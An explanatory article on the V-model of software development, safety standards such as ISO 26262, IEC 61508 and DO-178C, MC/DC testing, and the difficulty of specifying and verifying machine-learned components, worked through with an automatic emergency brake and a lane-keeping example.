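# The V-model and software safety processes for adaptive and machine-learned components

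## What are the V-model and the safety standards built on it?

The V-model organises system development so that each stage of design has a matching stage of testing. Engineers draw it as a letter V. Going down the left arm, they break broad requirements into more exact ones, until a programmer can write code from them. Going up the right arm, they assemble the pieces and check each assembly against the requirements at the same level on the left. Most standards for safety software in cars, aircraft and industrial plants assume this process or a similar one.

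Those standards were developed for software that people write line by line. In machine learning, an algorithm works out the software's behaviour from examples. Developers of automated vehicles already rely on such software to recognise pedestrians and other traffic, and the engineers responsible for its safety must decide how much of the V-model still applies. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US study, concludes that the V-model needs to change to suit learned components.

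An automatic emergency brake can serve as an example. Sensors at the front of a car measure the distance to whatever is ahead and the speed at which the gap is closing. Software divides the distance by that speed to get the time left before a collision, and if the time falls below a set limit, it applies the brakes without waiting for the driver. With an illustrative limit of 1.2 seconds, a car travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, starts braking 12 metres short of a pedestrian standing in the road. If it slows at 8 metres per second squared, it needs a little over 6 metres to stop. In the first version of this brake, a programmer has written all of the software, including the decision rule. The second version keeps the rule, but a learned component finds pedestrians in camera images and passes their positions to the rule.

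### Down one arm and up the other

System requirements are at the top of the left arm. They describe what the whole car must do, in terms that someone outside the software team would understand. The car must brake on its own when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and it must not brake hard when the road is clear. One level down, the system architecture divides the work between the sensors, a computer and the brake hydraulics, and specifies what passes between them. The software requirements then state what the computer's program must do, such as issuing a brake command within 50 milliseconds once the time to collision drops below 1.2 seconds.

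A software architecture splits that program into units. One might clean up the sensor readings, another calculate the time to collision, and a third make the decision. Unit design specifies the inputs, outputs and error handling of each, including what the calculating unit does when the closing speed is zero and the calculation would require dividing by zero. The code sits at the point of the V. Shishko and Chamberlain, in *Management Issues in Systems Engineering*, a NASA text, describe this successive refinement as a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which engineers keep dividing the system until the pieces are simple enough to handle.

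The right arm starts with unit tests. A tester runs the calculating and deciding units by themselves. A distance of 11 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second should produce a brake command, while 13 metres at the same speed should not. Integration tests then join the units and check that they interact as the architecture specifies, so that one unit does not send metres to another that works in feet. Software tests check the complete program against the software requirements, including the 50 milliseconds. Finally, system testers install the computer in a car and drive it towards a dummy on a test track to check it against the system requirements. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) describes the same pairing for the software levels in the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262.

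Ruparelia explains in *Software Development Lifecycle Models* that engineers define the checks for each level of the right arm while they are still working on the matching level of the left arm. This forces them to write testable requirements. Ruparelia's example of an untestable one is "user friendly", a legitimate wish that nobody can verify. "Brake in good time" would be untestable for the same reason.

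Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a product meets its stated requirements, from validation, which checks that the requirements, and the product built to them, serve the intended purpose. The National Academies describe the difference as building the system correctly versus building the right system. If the requirements for the brake mentioned only pedestrians taller than 1.2 metres, software that ignored every small child would pass verification at each level of the V, and only validation could expose the mistake.

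### Where the V came from

Several groups arrived at the V-model within a few years of each other. Rook published a V-diagram in *Controlling software projects*, in the *Software Engineering Journal*, in January 1986, so Ruparelia's history is too late in dating the model's first presentation to a 1991 symposium in Chattanooga, Tennessee. Rook's diagram alternates between phases of work and "baselines", the sets of documents or products that define the system at each point. The team verifies each design phase against the baseline before it, and each integration phase against the baseline on the opposite arm. The Chattanooga paper, by Kevin Forsberg and Harold Mooz, applied the V to whole systems, not only software. SEBoK's *Vee (V) Model (glossary)* (2024) summarizes their V as starting with user needs at the upper left and ending with a user-validated system at the upper right.

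The V-model is sometimes confused with Germany's V-Modell, a government method for running software projects whose name is short for *Vorgehensmodell*, or process model. According to lecture notes by Prechelt, the defence ministry began it in 1986, the interior ministry accepted a second version in 1993, and a 1997 revision adapted it to iterative development. V-Modell XT replaced it in 2005, and the federal administration has its own edition, ITZBund's *V-Modell XT Bund* (2019). Safety engineers who speak of "the V" normally mean the paired arms of Rook's diagram, not the German method.

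The V permits iteration, although its shape can suggest a timetable in which no phase may start until the previous one has finished. Rook, in the same article, called that reading quite unrealistic for large projects. Designers often have to explore a later phase before they can close an earlier one, problems that surface late send the team back to rework earlier documents, and customers change their minds. In the brake example, nobody can responsibly set the 1.2-second limit before someone has measured how noisy the sensor readings are. Fairley, Forsberg and colleagues, in *Vee Life Cycle Model*, likewise note that teams repeat many of the activities, and they place validation all along the V instead of saving it for the end. The two arms must agree when the work is done, so a team that changes a requirement has to revise the design and code below it and repeat the corresponding tests on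 the other arm.

### Hazards, traces and integrity levels

Safety work requires a hazard analysis before the requirements stage at the top left of the V. Engineers list the ways the system could cause harm, look for the causes, and estimate how likely and how serious each harm is. They use the results to decide which safety requirements the system needs.

*A structured and systematic model-based development method for automotive systems* (Beckers, Côté and colleagues, 2016) works through a case that Ford uses for training, a fictitious three-wheeled vehicle that leans into bends by itself. The analysts consider two malfunctions, no tilting and unintended tilting, and combine them with driving situations. Unintended tilting at speed makes the vehicle steer itself, so they set a safety goal of preventing it. Engineers break that goal down into functional safety requirements, which they assign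 to subsystems. They then break those down into technical safety requirements, which the carmaker hands to its suppliers. Test results go back up the same chain and into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

Traceability means recording links between each hazard and requirement and the design, code and tests that address it. A reviewer can follow the links forwards to find requirements that nobody has tested, and backwards to find code that no requirement calls for. Keeping these records consistent is laborious. Ford's safety templates, which engineers had applied in more than 20 projects, were Word and Excel files, and people copied data between them by hand. Beckers and colleagues proposed moving everything into a single model so that a program could check the links.

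The hazard analysis also sets an integrity level, a grade of required rigour that rises with the risk. ISO 26262 has four such grades, the automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, with D the most demanding. Below them sits a class called QM, for quality management, where a carmaker's normal quality measures suffice. Analysts reach the grade by scoring each hazardous event on three scales:

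- severity, from S0 to S3, for how badly it could injure people;
- exposure, from E0 to E4, for how often the driving situation arises;
- controllability, from C0 to C3, where a higher number means that the people involved have less chance of avoiding the harm.

The standard gives the result as a table, but engineers can get the same result by adding the three scores if none is zero. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Unintended tilting scored S3, E4 and C2, which adds up to 9 and matches the ASIL C that Beckers and colleagues report.

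The emergency brake can fail in two ways, and the two may get different grades. It might brake hard on a busy motorway with nothing ahead. Analysts might score that failure S3 and E4, and also C3 if they think the driver behind has almost no chance of stopping, which would make it ASIL D. The system might instead fail to brake when a pedestrian steps out. The driver can still brake in that case, so analysts may score controllability more leniently and arrive at a lower grade, even though the pedestrian could die. The grade passes from the safety goal down to the software requirements and determines how much checking the software gets.

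### Three standards

IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems across industries, such as the equipment that shuts down a chemical plant when pressure climbs too high. Mohseni and colleagues reduce it to two principles. One is a safety life cycle, an engineering process meant to find and remove design errors. The other is a probabilistic analysis of what happens when parts fail.

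IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a safety function in continuous use, SIL 1 corresponds to fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 to fewer than one in 100 million hours. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, so engineers cannot calculate such a rate for code as they can for hardware. For software, the standard instead lists development and testing techniques for each level, and recommends more of them, more strongly, as the level rises.

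ISO 26262, first published in 2011, adapts IEC 61508 to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. It runs from hazard analysis through production to scrapping, and its Part 6 contains the V-model for software. Higher ASILs call for stricter methods. This is clearest in unit testing, where structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised, is used to judge whether there are enough tests. Depending on the level, the tests must execute every statement, take every branch, or achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires showing that each condition in a decision can independently change the decision's outcome. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so a separate standard covers cases such as a camera that works exactly as designed but fails to detect a pedestrian.

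DO-178C governs software aboard aircraft. RTCA, a US body in which industry and regulators jointly write aviation standards, issued it in 2011, and aviation authorities accept compliance with it as one way to show that software is fit for certification. It does not descend from IEC 61508. Its grades, called design assurance levels (DALs), run from A, where a software failure could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. This is the opposite direction to the automotive grades. Engineers determine the level through a safety assessment of the aircraft and its systems, which they carry out under other documents.

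DO-178C sets different objectives for each software level. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, level D software 26, and level E software none. One objective is that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones. For some objectives at the higher levels, someone other than the person who did the work must check it. The required test coverage also rises, from every statement at level C to every decision at level B and MC/DC at level A.

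Under DO-178C, the developer chooses the life cycle but must describe it in a plan and produce evidence for each objective. The standard does not require a V-shaped schedule, so a team could build the software in a dozen small increments and still comply. Engineers still often draw the process as a V because the objectives link each level of requirements to the level above it and to the tests.

### The machine-learning terms

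The second version of the emergency brake contains a neural network, a program made of many simple arithmetic steps. Its results depend on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers first collect training data, here thousands of street images on which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian. A training algorithm then sets the weights automatically. It repeatedly runs the images through the network, compares the network's boxes with the hand-drawn ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The finished network takes in a new camera image and outputs boxes, each with a score for how strongly the image matches what the network has learned to label as a pedestrian.

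A network can do very well on its training images by memorising them. Developers therefore measure its errors on a held-out test set of labelled images that play no part in training. The National Academies also recommend that a separate team collect the data for verification and validation, in line with the older rule that the people who check a safety system should not be the people who built it.

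A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, and that behaviour is fixed before use. Every car leaves the factory with the same weights in its pedestrian detector, which stay fixed until the manufacturer installs a new version. An adaptive component keeps changing its behaviour in service, so two cars sold with identical software may behave differently a year later. It need not contain a neural network. A brake controller that keeps re-estimating how well its worn pads grip, and adjusts the 1.2-second limit to match, is adaptive even if a programmer wrote every line of it.

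## Why does checking code against requirements count as safety evidence?

A passed test shows only that a program gave the expected output for one input. It supports the claim that the system is safe when the hazard analysis has found the ways the system could hurt someone, the requirements rule them out, the design and code meet the requirements, and the tests check that they do. If any of these steps fails, the test can still pass but have no bearing on the hazard.

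According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), which draws on earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, the left arm of the V assumes that developers can fully specify a component's behaviour and verify each refinement against its specification. If they cannot do both, a safety argument cannot trace the finished code's behaviour back through the design and the safety requirements to the hazards. Salay et al. note that aerospace relies on the same assumption.

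### Six assumptions

Written out in full, the argument needs six things to be true.

- Engineers can specify the behaviour fully. A tester needs to know the right answer in advance, and has only the requirements to get it from. Where they are silent, nobody writes a test.
- Each refinement preserves the level above. If the code meets the unit design, and the unit design meets the software requirements, then the code meets the software requirements too. Engineers can then check one step at a time.
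- Every piece of code traces to a requirement. Tests that engineers derive from the requirements may never run code that no requirement asked for.
- People can read the design. Reviewers have to judge whether it does what the requirements demand, including in cases that no test covers. ISO 26262 limits the size of components, and Salay and colleagues point out that dividing a system into components helps human assessors understand it.
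- Structural coverage exposes untested or unintended code. Engineers can investigate whatever their tests left unexercised.
- An unchanged part stays checked. A team that alters one unit can repeat the tests which that change affects and rely on the old results for everything else.

### The brake, from hazard to test

Suppose the programmed brake follows this rule: brake if an object is confirmed AND the time to collision is below 1.2 seconds AND the driver is not overriding. Each condition addresses a hazard. Requiring confirmation, which might mean that the radar has detected the object in three successive readings, guards against hard braking on a busy motorway with nothing ahead. The time limit addresses the risk of hitting a pedestrian the driver has not noticed. The override condition leaves control with a driver who is already steering around the obstacle.

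Engineers record the links between each hazard and the requirements, code and tests that address it. A reviewer can trace the hazard of braking with nothing ahead to a safety goal, then to the software requirement that an object be confirmed before the car brakes, then to a condition in the unit that decides whether to brake, and then to a test that the car does not brake for an unconfirmed object. If that test fails, the engineers can tell which hazard is unresolved.

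Three conditions that can each be true or false make eight combinations. MC/DC needs only four of them.

| Test | Object confirmed | Time below 1.2 s | Driver not overriding | Expected result | Error the test would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | brake | The program never brakes, or reads a condition the wrong way round |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no braking | The program ignores confirmation |
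| 3 | yes | no | yes | no braking | The program ignores the time to collision |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no braking | The program ignores the driver |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the object is confirmed, so confirmation must have changed the result. In the same way, tests 1 and 3 isolate the effect of the time to collision, and tests 1 and 4 isolate the effect of the override. If the programmer typed OR instead of either AND, at least two of the four tests would fail.

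The remaining four combinations have two or three false conditions. A correct program does not brake in any of them, and tests 2 to 4 have already shown that one false condition is enough to prevent braking. The program might still contain an extra clause that makes it brake in one of these untested cases. But that clause would add its own conditions, and the coverage analysis would report a gap because the four tests never show those conditions affecting the result.

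Weaker coverage measures miss more errors. If the unit consists of the rule and a brake command, Test 1 alone achieves statement coverage, but it would also pass if the rule used OR instead of AND. Two tests are enough for decision coverage, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, but both would also pass if the rule braked on confirmation alone.

A decision with *n* independent inputs has 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, while MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) is a guide to the MC/DC requirement in DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. It reproduces a count of about 20,000 logical expressions from five units of level A airborne software. More than 80% had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 inputs at 100 tests a second would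 take almost 22 years, while MC/DC might need 37 tests.

Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure of testing, not a method of testing. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and only then look at which parts of the code the tests exercised. Suppose a programmer left in a branch that switches off braking while a diagnostic plug is connected. No requirement mentions the plug, so every test passes, but the coverage report shows a branch that never ran. The team must then find out whether a test is missing, a requirement was never written down, or the branch should be removed. Testers who filled the gap by writing a new test from the code would tend to accept whatever the program did as correct, and they couldn't notice a requirement that the programmer had forgotten to implement.

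Tests that achieve full MC/DC can still miss mistakes. MC/DC treats "time below 1.2 seconds" as a single yes or no, so testers could satisfy it with times of half a second and five seconds. If the programmer had typed 2.1 instead of 1.2, both tests would still give the expected result. Finding the error requires a test near the limit, such as the one with 13 metres at 10 metres per second, which should not trigger the brake.

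The result also depends on how the programmer divides the rule into statements. Suppose one statement combines confirmation and time into a value called "danger", and a second combines danger with the override. If test 2 is changed so that the driver is overriding as well, the four tests achieve MC/DC on each statement taken separately, yet a program that ignored confirmation would issue the right brake command in all four. Hayhurst and colleagues show the same effect with a different expression.

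### Why hardware gets a number and software gets a procedure

The brake's computer can fail because a chip overheats or a solder joint cracks. Such failures happen at random, and a manufacturer can estimate their rate from large numbers of identical parts, so a numerical target is meaningful. If one computer is not reliable enough, the designers can add a second. Two independent computers rarely fail in the same hour, so the pair fails much less often than either alone.

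A design fault is different because every copy has it from the first day. If the limit is 2.1 seconds in one car, it is the same in all of them, and each car will brake too early whenever the situation arises. A second computer running the same program makes the same mistake at the same moment. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, a NASA study of 55 incidents, Prokop calls this a common-cause error and suggests that many, if not all, of the incidents could count as one. Having separate teams write the program only partly solves this. Prokop cites an experiment by Brilliant and colleagues in which programs written from the same specification failed together substantially more often than chance would predict.

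According to Hayhurst and colleagues, the statistical methods that work for physical devices do not carry over to software, and at the time they wrote, nobody had defined an objective test measure of software quality. Using testing alone to demonstrate the very low failure rates that the standards require would also take far more hours than a project has.

The standards therefore rely on lists of techniques for each integrity level. For handling errors in the software architecture, one technique ISO 26262 lists is graceful degradation, in which a system falls back to a reduced service. The standard recommends it at ASIL A and B and highly recommends it at C and D. It makes no recommendation for or against independent parallel redundancy at A and B, recommends it at C, and highly recommends it at D.

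Each listed technique is meant to prevent or catch some design faults, so a developer who applies more of them should leave fewer behind. This is plausible, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from the techniques used. An "ASIL D" label on a program indicates how hard its developers were supposed to look for faults, but not how many faults remain.

### Serious faults in programmed systems

Spacecraft offer a good test of the first assumption because their builders document errors carefully and their software has no machine-learned components. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) examined errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo probes. Lutz classified 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. For each one, Lutz looked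 for the fault in the program, the human mistake behind it, and the weakness in the process that made the mistake likely.

In 52% of the Voyager cases and 47% of the Galileo cases, the software had the required function but did not behave as its functional requirements specified. Checking code against requirements is supposed to catch such faults, and on both projects testers found them before deployment, though later than desired. In other cases the programmers had left out a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable, or had mishandled an interaction with another component. Wrong values in a condition or limit, like the mistyped 2.1 seconds, had a 73% chance of being safety-related.

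Requirements were much more prominent among the human mistakes that Lutz found behind these faults. Apart from the interface faults, the main cause was that developers had failed to recognise or understand a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related errors of that kind, a requirement was missing. The interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers. Errors that did not threaten safety more often originated in the design phase.

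Lutz's figures weaken the assumption that the requirements are fully specified, although the study covered only two spacecraft and could count only errors that somebody had found. A tester working only from the documents would have had no test for a requirement missing from them. Presumably someone recognised the behaviour as wrong because they knew the spacecraft, which is closer to validation than to verification. Lutz and Mikulski later found, in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, that engineers on complicated embedded systems keep discovering requirements during and after deployment.

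Prokop's incidents, from 1962 to 2023, are failures that reached operation or came close to causing a loss. Prokop judged that additional code could have averted 40% of them, mostly situations that nobody had anticipated or written a requirement for. Only 16% were traditional programming errors. In one incident, in 2007, the F-22 fighter's software ran into trouble when the aircraft crossed the international date line on its first overseas deployment. Prokop doubts that anyone would have thought to write a requirement about the date line, and suggests that testing under realistic flight conditions would have been a better way to find the problem.

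These percentages should be read with some caution. More than half of the incidents involved spacecraft, which often meet conditions that nobody can reproduce on the ground, and the study does not count systems that worked. Some projects on the list did not follow a modern safety standard, and Prokop acknowledges that the categories are subjective. Even so, Prokop and Lutz studied different stages of a system's life, and both found that gaps in the requirements caused a large share of the problems.

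The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, one of the 55 incidents, is a good test of the assumption that an unchanged part stays checked. Easterbrook (2005) reconstructs the decisions that led to it. The engineers had reused Ariane 4's software for the inertial reference system, which tracks the rocket's motion, and thought it unwise to alter code that had worked well. One conversion in the software could overflow if a number grew too large. Analysis for Ariane 4 had indicated that an overflow was physically impossible, and the programmers had left the conversion unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80%.

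The requirements for the software reused from Ariane 4 included no data for Ariane 5's different trajectory, and a number overflowed in flight. The designers had assumed that any such fault would be a random hardware failure, so the navigation unit shut down to let a backup take over, but the backup ran the same software. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket began to break up 33 seconds after launch. Prokop classifies this as a programming error in which no code was missing, though it could equally be called a missing requirement.

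The emergency brake could fail in the same way without anyone changing its code. At 36 km/h it starts braking 12 metres from a pedestrian, which is more than enough for a car that slows at 8 metres per second squared. If the manufacturer installs the same software in a loaded van that slows at only 4, the van needs 12.5 metres to stop. The old test results still hold for the program. But the 1.2-second limit depended on how quickly the car could stop, and unless somebody recorded that dependence, the van's engineers will have no trace link to it.

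### Does following the process show that a product is safe?

Critics of the standards also made a broader complaint that a developer could follow every step and still have no direct evidence that the product was safe. The US National Research Council made this argument in its 2007 report *Software for Dependable Systems*. Its committee wanted developers to state explicitly which properties a system must have, and under what assumptions about its surroundings, and then provide evidence that the system has them. Following a disciplined process could contribute to that evidence but was not enough on its own.

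The brake example illustrates the committee's objection. The manufacturer might hold signed minutes from every review, a complete set of trace links and an MC/DC report with no gaps, even if the requirements had left out small children. If it had explicitly claimed that the car brakes for children, someone would have had to ask for the evidence.

Defenders of the standards can point to the safety record of airliners, whose makers have followed demanding software processes for decades. *System Theoretic Framework for Assuring Safety and Dependability* (Atherton, 2005), a thesis on aircraft engine controls, gives both sides some support. It describes commercial aerospace as having a generally good safety record, a strong safety culture and a long-standing emphasis on improving its processes. But it also reports that engineers keep finding many design and requirements errors during and after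 development.

The safety record of airliners is a good reason to keep the process, but it cannot show how much the process contributes. Airliners also have redundant hardware, trained pilots and thorough accident investigations, and there is no comparable fleet whose developers ignored the software standards. The safety record also cannot show whether modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is worth its cost, or whether the careful people who carry it out would have built good software anyway. The National Research Council's position is stronger because it would keep the process documentation and add the claims that the documentation is supposed to support.

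Two of the six assumptions were clearly unreliable even before machine learning. Developers often could not fully specify how conventional software should behave, and the checks on an unchanged part remained valid only while its surroundings stayed the same. Refinement also failed where teams misunderstood one another, as Lutz's interface faults show, although testers could discover the mismatch when they joined the parts.

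Traceability, readable designs and structural coverage worked better, although a logical expression with 36 conditions is hard for anyone to read and coverage cannot reveal a wrong requirement. A reviewer of conventional software could usually see when one of them had failed, because the link was missing, the code was incomprehensible or a branch had never run. The engineers could then fix the problem.

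## Can the task of a learned component be specified?

In the second version of the emergency brake, the programmed decision rule still has a full specification. The neural network needs a requirement too, and the obvious one is "detect pedestrians".

### Where the refinement stops

Engineers can refine this requirement partway down the left arm of the V. The car must brake when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, so the system architecture assigns pedestrian detection to a camera and a network. A software requirement might then state that the network must put a box around every pedestrian within 40 metres, 20 times a second. Each statement is more exact than the one above it, and a reviewer can trace them all to the hazard of hitting a pedestrian.

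The next step down should give a programmer a way to compute the box from the camera's pixels. For the unit that calculates the time to collision, one division was enough. For the detector, someone might write "an upright shape with a head, two arms and two legs". That description excludes a person in a wheelchair, a person in a long coat and a child half hidden by a parked car, and it includes a shop-window dummy. Each exception needs another rule, and the rules describe limbs and coats, while the program receives only brightness values.

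The design documents for a learned pedestrian detector describe a type of network and a training algorithm. Both are general-purpose, and the same network trained on other images would find traffic cones. Only the weights make it a pedestrian detector, and no document higher up the V determines what the weights should be.

Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, who worked for the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car-parts supplier Bosch, described this break in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012), before neural networks were common in cars. They pointed out that each step down the V relies on some model of the world. For anti-lock brakes, the physical models of how a car moves are complete enough for engineers to derive a full technical specification.

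An airbag relies on a cruder model, in which a certain acceleration counts as an accident. Spanfelner and colleagues cite a German court case from 2009 in which a pothole produced that acceleration, set off the airbag and led to an accident. The model was wrong about the pothole, but because it specified a result for every possible acceleration, engineers could study in advance where it was likely to be wrong.

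For recognising objects, they have no such model to study. They have labelled samples, perhaps thousands of hours of recorded driving, which cover a tiny part of what a car can meet on the road. Nothing specifies the right output for the rest. Spanfelner and colleagues call this a gap in the refinement chain and regard the sample data as only a partial specification.

The gap reappears on the right arm of the V. Unit tests can show that the network does its arithmetic correctly and that the training algorithm works as designed, but neither result shows whether the car will brake for a pedestrian. A network that handles all its samples correctly meets its only specification. If it misses a pedestrian in another image, it violates the safety goal without containing a software error in the usual sense. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a straight line fitted to a few points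 on a sine curve. The line passes close to every sample but is badly wrong a little further along.

### Is "pedestrian" impossible to define?

Salay and colleagues agree that a training set is an incomplete specification, and argue that more effort may not complete it because much of what a car has to perceive consists of human categories. They cite psychological research suggesting that rules capture such categories only in part, and that people also need examples. If that is right, it may be impossible to specify "pedestrian" in full, and learning from examples may be the only way to build a detector.

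The claim that a pedestrian detector's task cannot be specified is more convincing for patterns of pixels than for the definition of a pedestrian. A labelling guide can state that a person in a wheelchair counts as a pedestrian and a shop-window dummy does not. A tester who places a test figure 12 metres in front of the car knows what the detector should report. But nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels should produce that report.

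This makes each test less informative. In the programmed brake, a test at 13 metres and 10 metres per second was also evidence about 14 metres, because the rule treats the two distances alike. No requirement specifies which photographs a network will treat alike. Testing every possible photograph is infeasible, since even a grey image of 20 by 20 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10<sup>963</sup> possible versions.

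According to the National Academies, safety depends on the assumption that the network behaves smoothly, so that an input between two training examples gets a response between their labels. They add that some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty with this.

The argument does not apply to every learned component. Suppose a supplier has a table of stopping distances for 200 speeds and 50 levels of road grip, and trains a small network to reproduce it because the network takes up less memory. A tester can check the network's outputs against all 10,000 entries, and against the formula that produced the table for values between them. If the table is wrong, that is an ordinary requirements error. Researchers have trained networks in this way for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that otherwise needs a very large table.

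Salay and colleagues suggest that ISO 26262 could require conventional programming wherever a function can be fully specified, which would rule out the compressed table. That is stricter than the specification argument requires, since the table has a specification. The important difference between the table and the pedestrian detector is that people can calculate the right output from the input only for the table. To check the detector, they have to find out what is in the scene by some other means, such as looking, and compare the detector's output with that.

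### What engineers can require instead

Nobody in this debate proposes giving up learned detectors. Salay and colleagues would relax the demand for a complete specification and ask for partial ones where possible. Their example is that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet (2.7 metres) tall, so software can discard any taller detection as false. Developers can build such properties into the training or check them on the finished network. Another such property might be that a pedestrian cannot move 20 metres between two images taken a twentieth of a second apart.

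Rules like these catch absurd outputs. They help much less with a missed pedestrian, because an empty road is a perfectly plausible output.

Engineers can set requirements for the training data and check them before training begins. For example, they can require images of children, wheelchair users and people pushing prams, at dusk and in rain. Salay and colleagues accept that the collection will never be complete, and propose measuring how well it covers the specified categories, much as testers of ordinary software settle for coverage because they cannot try every input. The categories need deliberate attention because dangerous situations are often rare, and a car that simply drives around with a camera will record few of them.

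A team can also set performance targets, which trace to the hazard more directly. At 36 km/h, the brake has to act 12 metres from the pedestrian. If the decision rule requires a detection in three images in a row, at 20 images a second, the car travels another metre between the first image and the third. The network must therefore detect the pedestrian by the time the car is about 13 metres away, a figure the team can derive without defining what a pedestrian looks like. A miss at 60 metres does no harm at this speed.

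A single target for all pedestrians can hide poor performance on a small group. If a test set has 9,500 adults and 500 children, a detector that finds 99% of the adults but only 80% of the children still finds 98% of the people overall. Engineers can prevent this by setting separate targets for each distance, type of weather and type of person, but the number of targets grows quickly. Four distances, five kinds of weather, three levels of light and six types of person make 360 combinations, each of which needs its own test images.

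Each target for missed pedestrians also needs a matching target for false alarms, because making a detector more sensitive so that it misses fewer people also makes it report more people who are not there. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a radar-based emergency brake that might mistake a drinks can or a gully cover for a car. Better sensors would help, but the researchers doubt that any sensor could eliminate the problem. For example, the dummy cars used in development look like real cars to a sensor, but hitting one does no damage.

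They therefore propose that manufacturers accept some rate of wrong decisions and justify it. The manufacturer would identify the conditions that interfere with the sensor, test combinations of them, estimate how often the whole system would violate its safety goal, and compare the result with a rate agreed in advance. After launch, it would check the estimate against what happens on the road. The manufacturer would thus claim that the software's errors are rare enough, rather than that the software is correct. Salay and colleagues doubt that better training data alone could make errors rare enough at the higher ASILs, and want safeguards around the network as well.

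### Equal scores, different behaviour

Another weakness of performance targets is that very different networks can meet the same one. Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs on the same images end with different weights. Salay and colleagues note that the resulting networks can differ greatly in structure even if they behave alike. D'Amour and colleagues (2022) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that such networks may behave differently once conditions change. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance.

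*Facing failure to generalize*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, describes how the researchers built many models with each procedure and compared them on an ordinary test set and on other data. For networks that recognise an eye disease, they compared results on images from different cameras. They tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on ObjectNet, which shows some of the same kinds of object from different angles and against different backgrounds. Other experiments covered language processing, genomics and predicting clinical risk from health records.

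Models that looked equivalent on the ordinary test set differed on the new data. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from the more familiar problem of training a model on data that do not suit its use. According to Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, behaviour in deployment can be inconsistent even after developers have dealt with the known problems, and can vary from one training run to the next.

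The experiments did not involve driving, but a pedestrian detector could have the same problem. Suppose two detectors both meet the requirement by finding 98% of the people in a test set of summer images. One relies mainly on legs and the other on the outline of the head and shoulders. In winter, long coats hide the legs, and the first detector begins to miss people.

Two programmers who implement the same braking rule will also write different code. This is harmless because the rule specifies the output for all eight combinations of its conditions, so any correct program must give the same answers. A target of 98% on a set of images leaves open which 2% the detector may miss, and it doesn't cover other kinds of images.

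Engineers can narrow the choice by adding requirements, but only for conditions they have thought of. A target for people in winter clothing would have excluded the detector that relies on legs, provided the team tested the network it meant to install and not another one trained the same way.

### From a lane departure to an accuracy figure

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025), Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York worked through every step from a hazard to targets for a network. Their example is a function that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway. A network finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker calculates how far the car is from the centre, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 metres wide, the lane is 3.7 metres wide, and the speed is a constant 31 metres per second (about 112 km/h).

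The top requirement is that the car stays within a safe area of the road, with a probability of failure below one in 100 million per hour. The group derived from this a requirement that the error in the car's perceived sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 images in a row. The tracker may fill in missing markings from earlier images for at most 0.94 seconds.

An ordinary requirement for the network would be that it must output the lane positions whenever the markings are visible. Shahbeigi and colleagues consider this inadequate for a component that will sometimes be wrong. Their template also asks for the context, the quantity to measure, its limit, the number of images over which the limit applies, an acceptable probability of failure, and a level of confidence. They then translated the requirements into figures that machine-learning developers already use:

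- an accuracy, or share of correct classifications, of at least 0.889;
- a recall, or share of the real markings that the network finds, above 0.910;
- a precision, or share of the reported markings that are real, above 0.995;
- a mean squared error in the position of correctly found markings below 0.66 metres.

These figures apply in one context, such as sunny weather. The engineers then vary the conditions, for example to rain, and attach requirements to each context until the contexts cover the whole operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which the system must work. They may leave out a condition that does not affect the network, such as air temperature, but must record the decision. A table links every figure to the top requirement and points to the reasoning behind each link, a practice familiar to reviewers of conventional software.

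The links are better supported than the numbers. A single misclassified image has little effect on a moving car, but errors tend to occur in consecutive images, because whatever hid the marking in one image is usually still there in the next. The group allowed for this with a growth factor of 1.05 and calculated that the network needed an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then set the requirement at 0.889, citing validation results that they do not present and other safeguards in the design. This raised the permitted share of wrong classifications from 2.7% to 11.1%.

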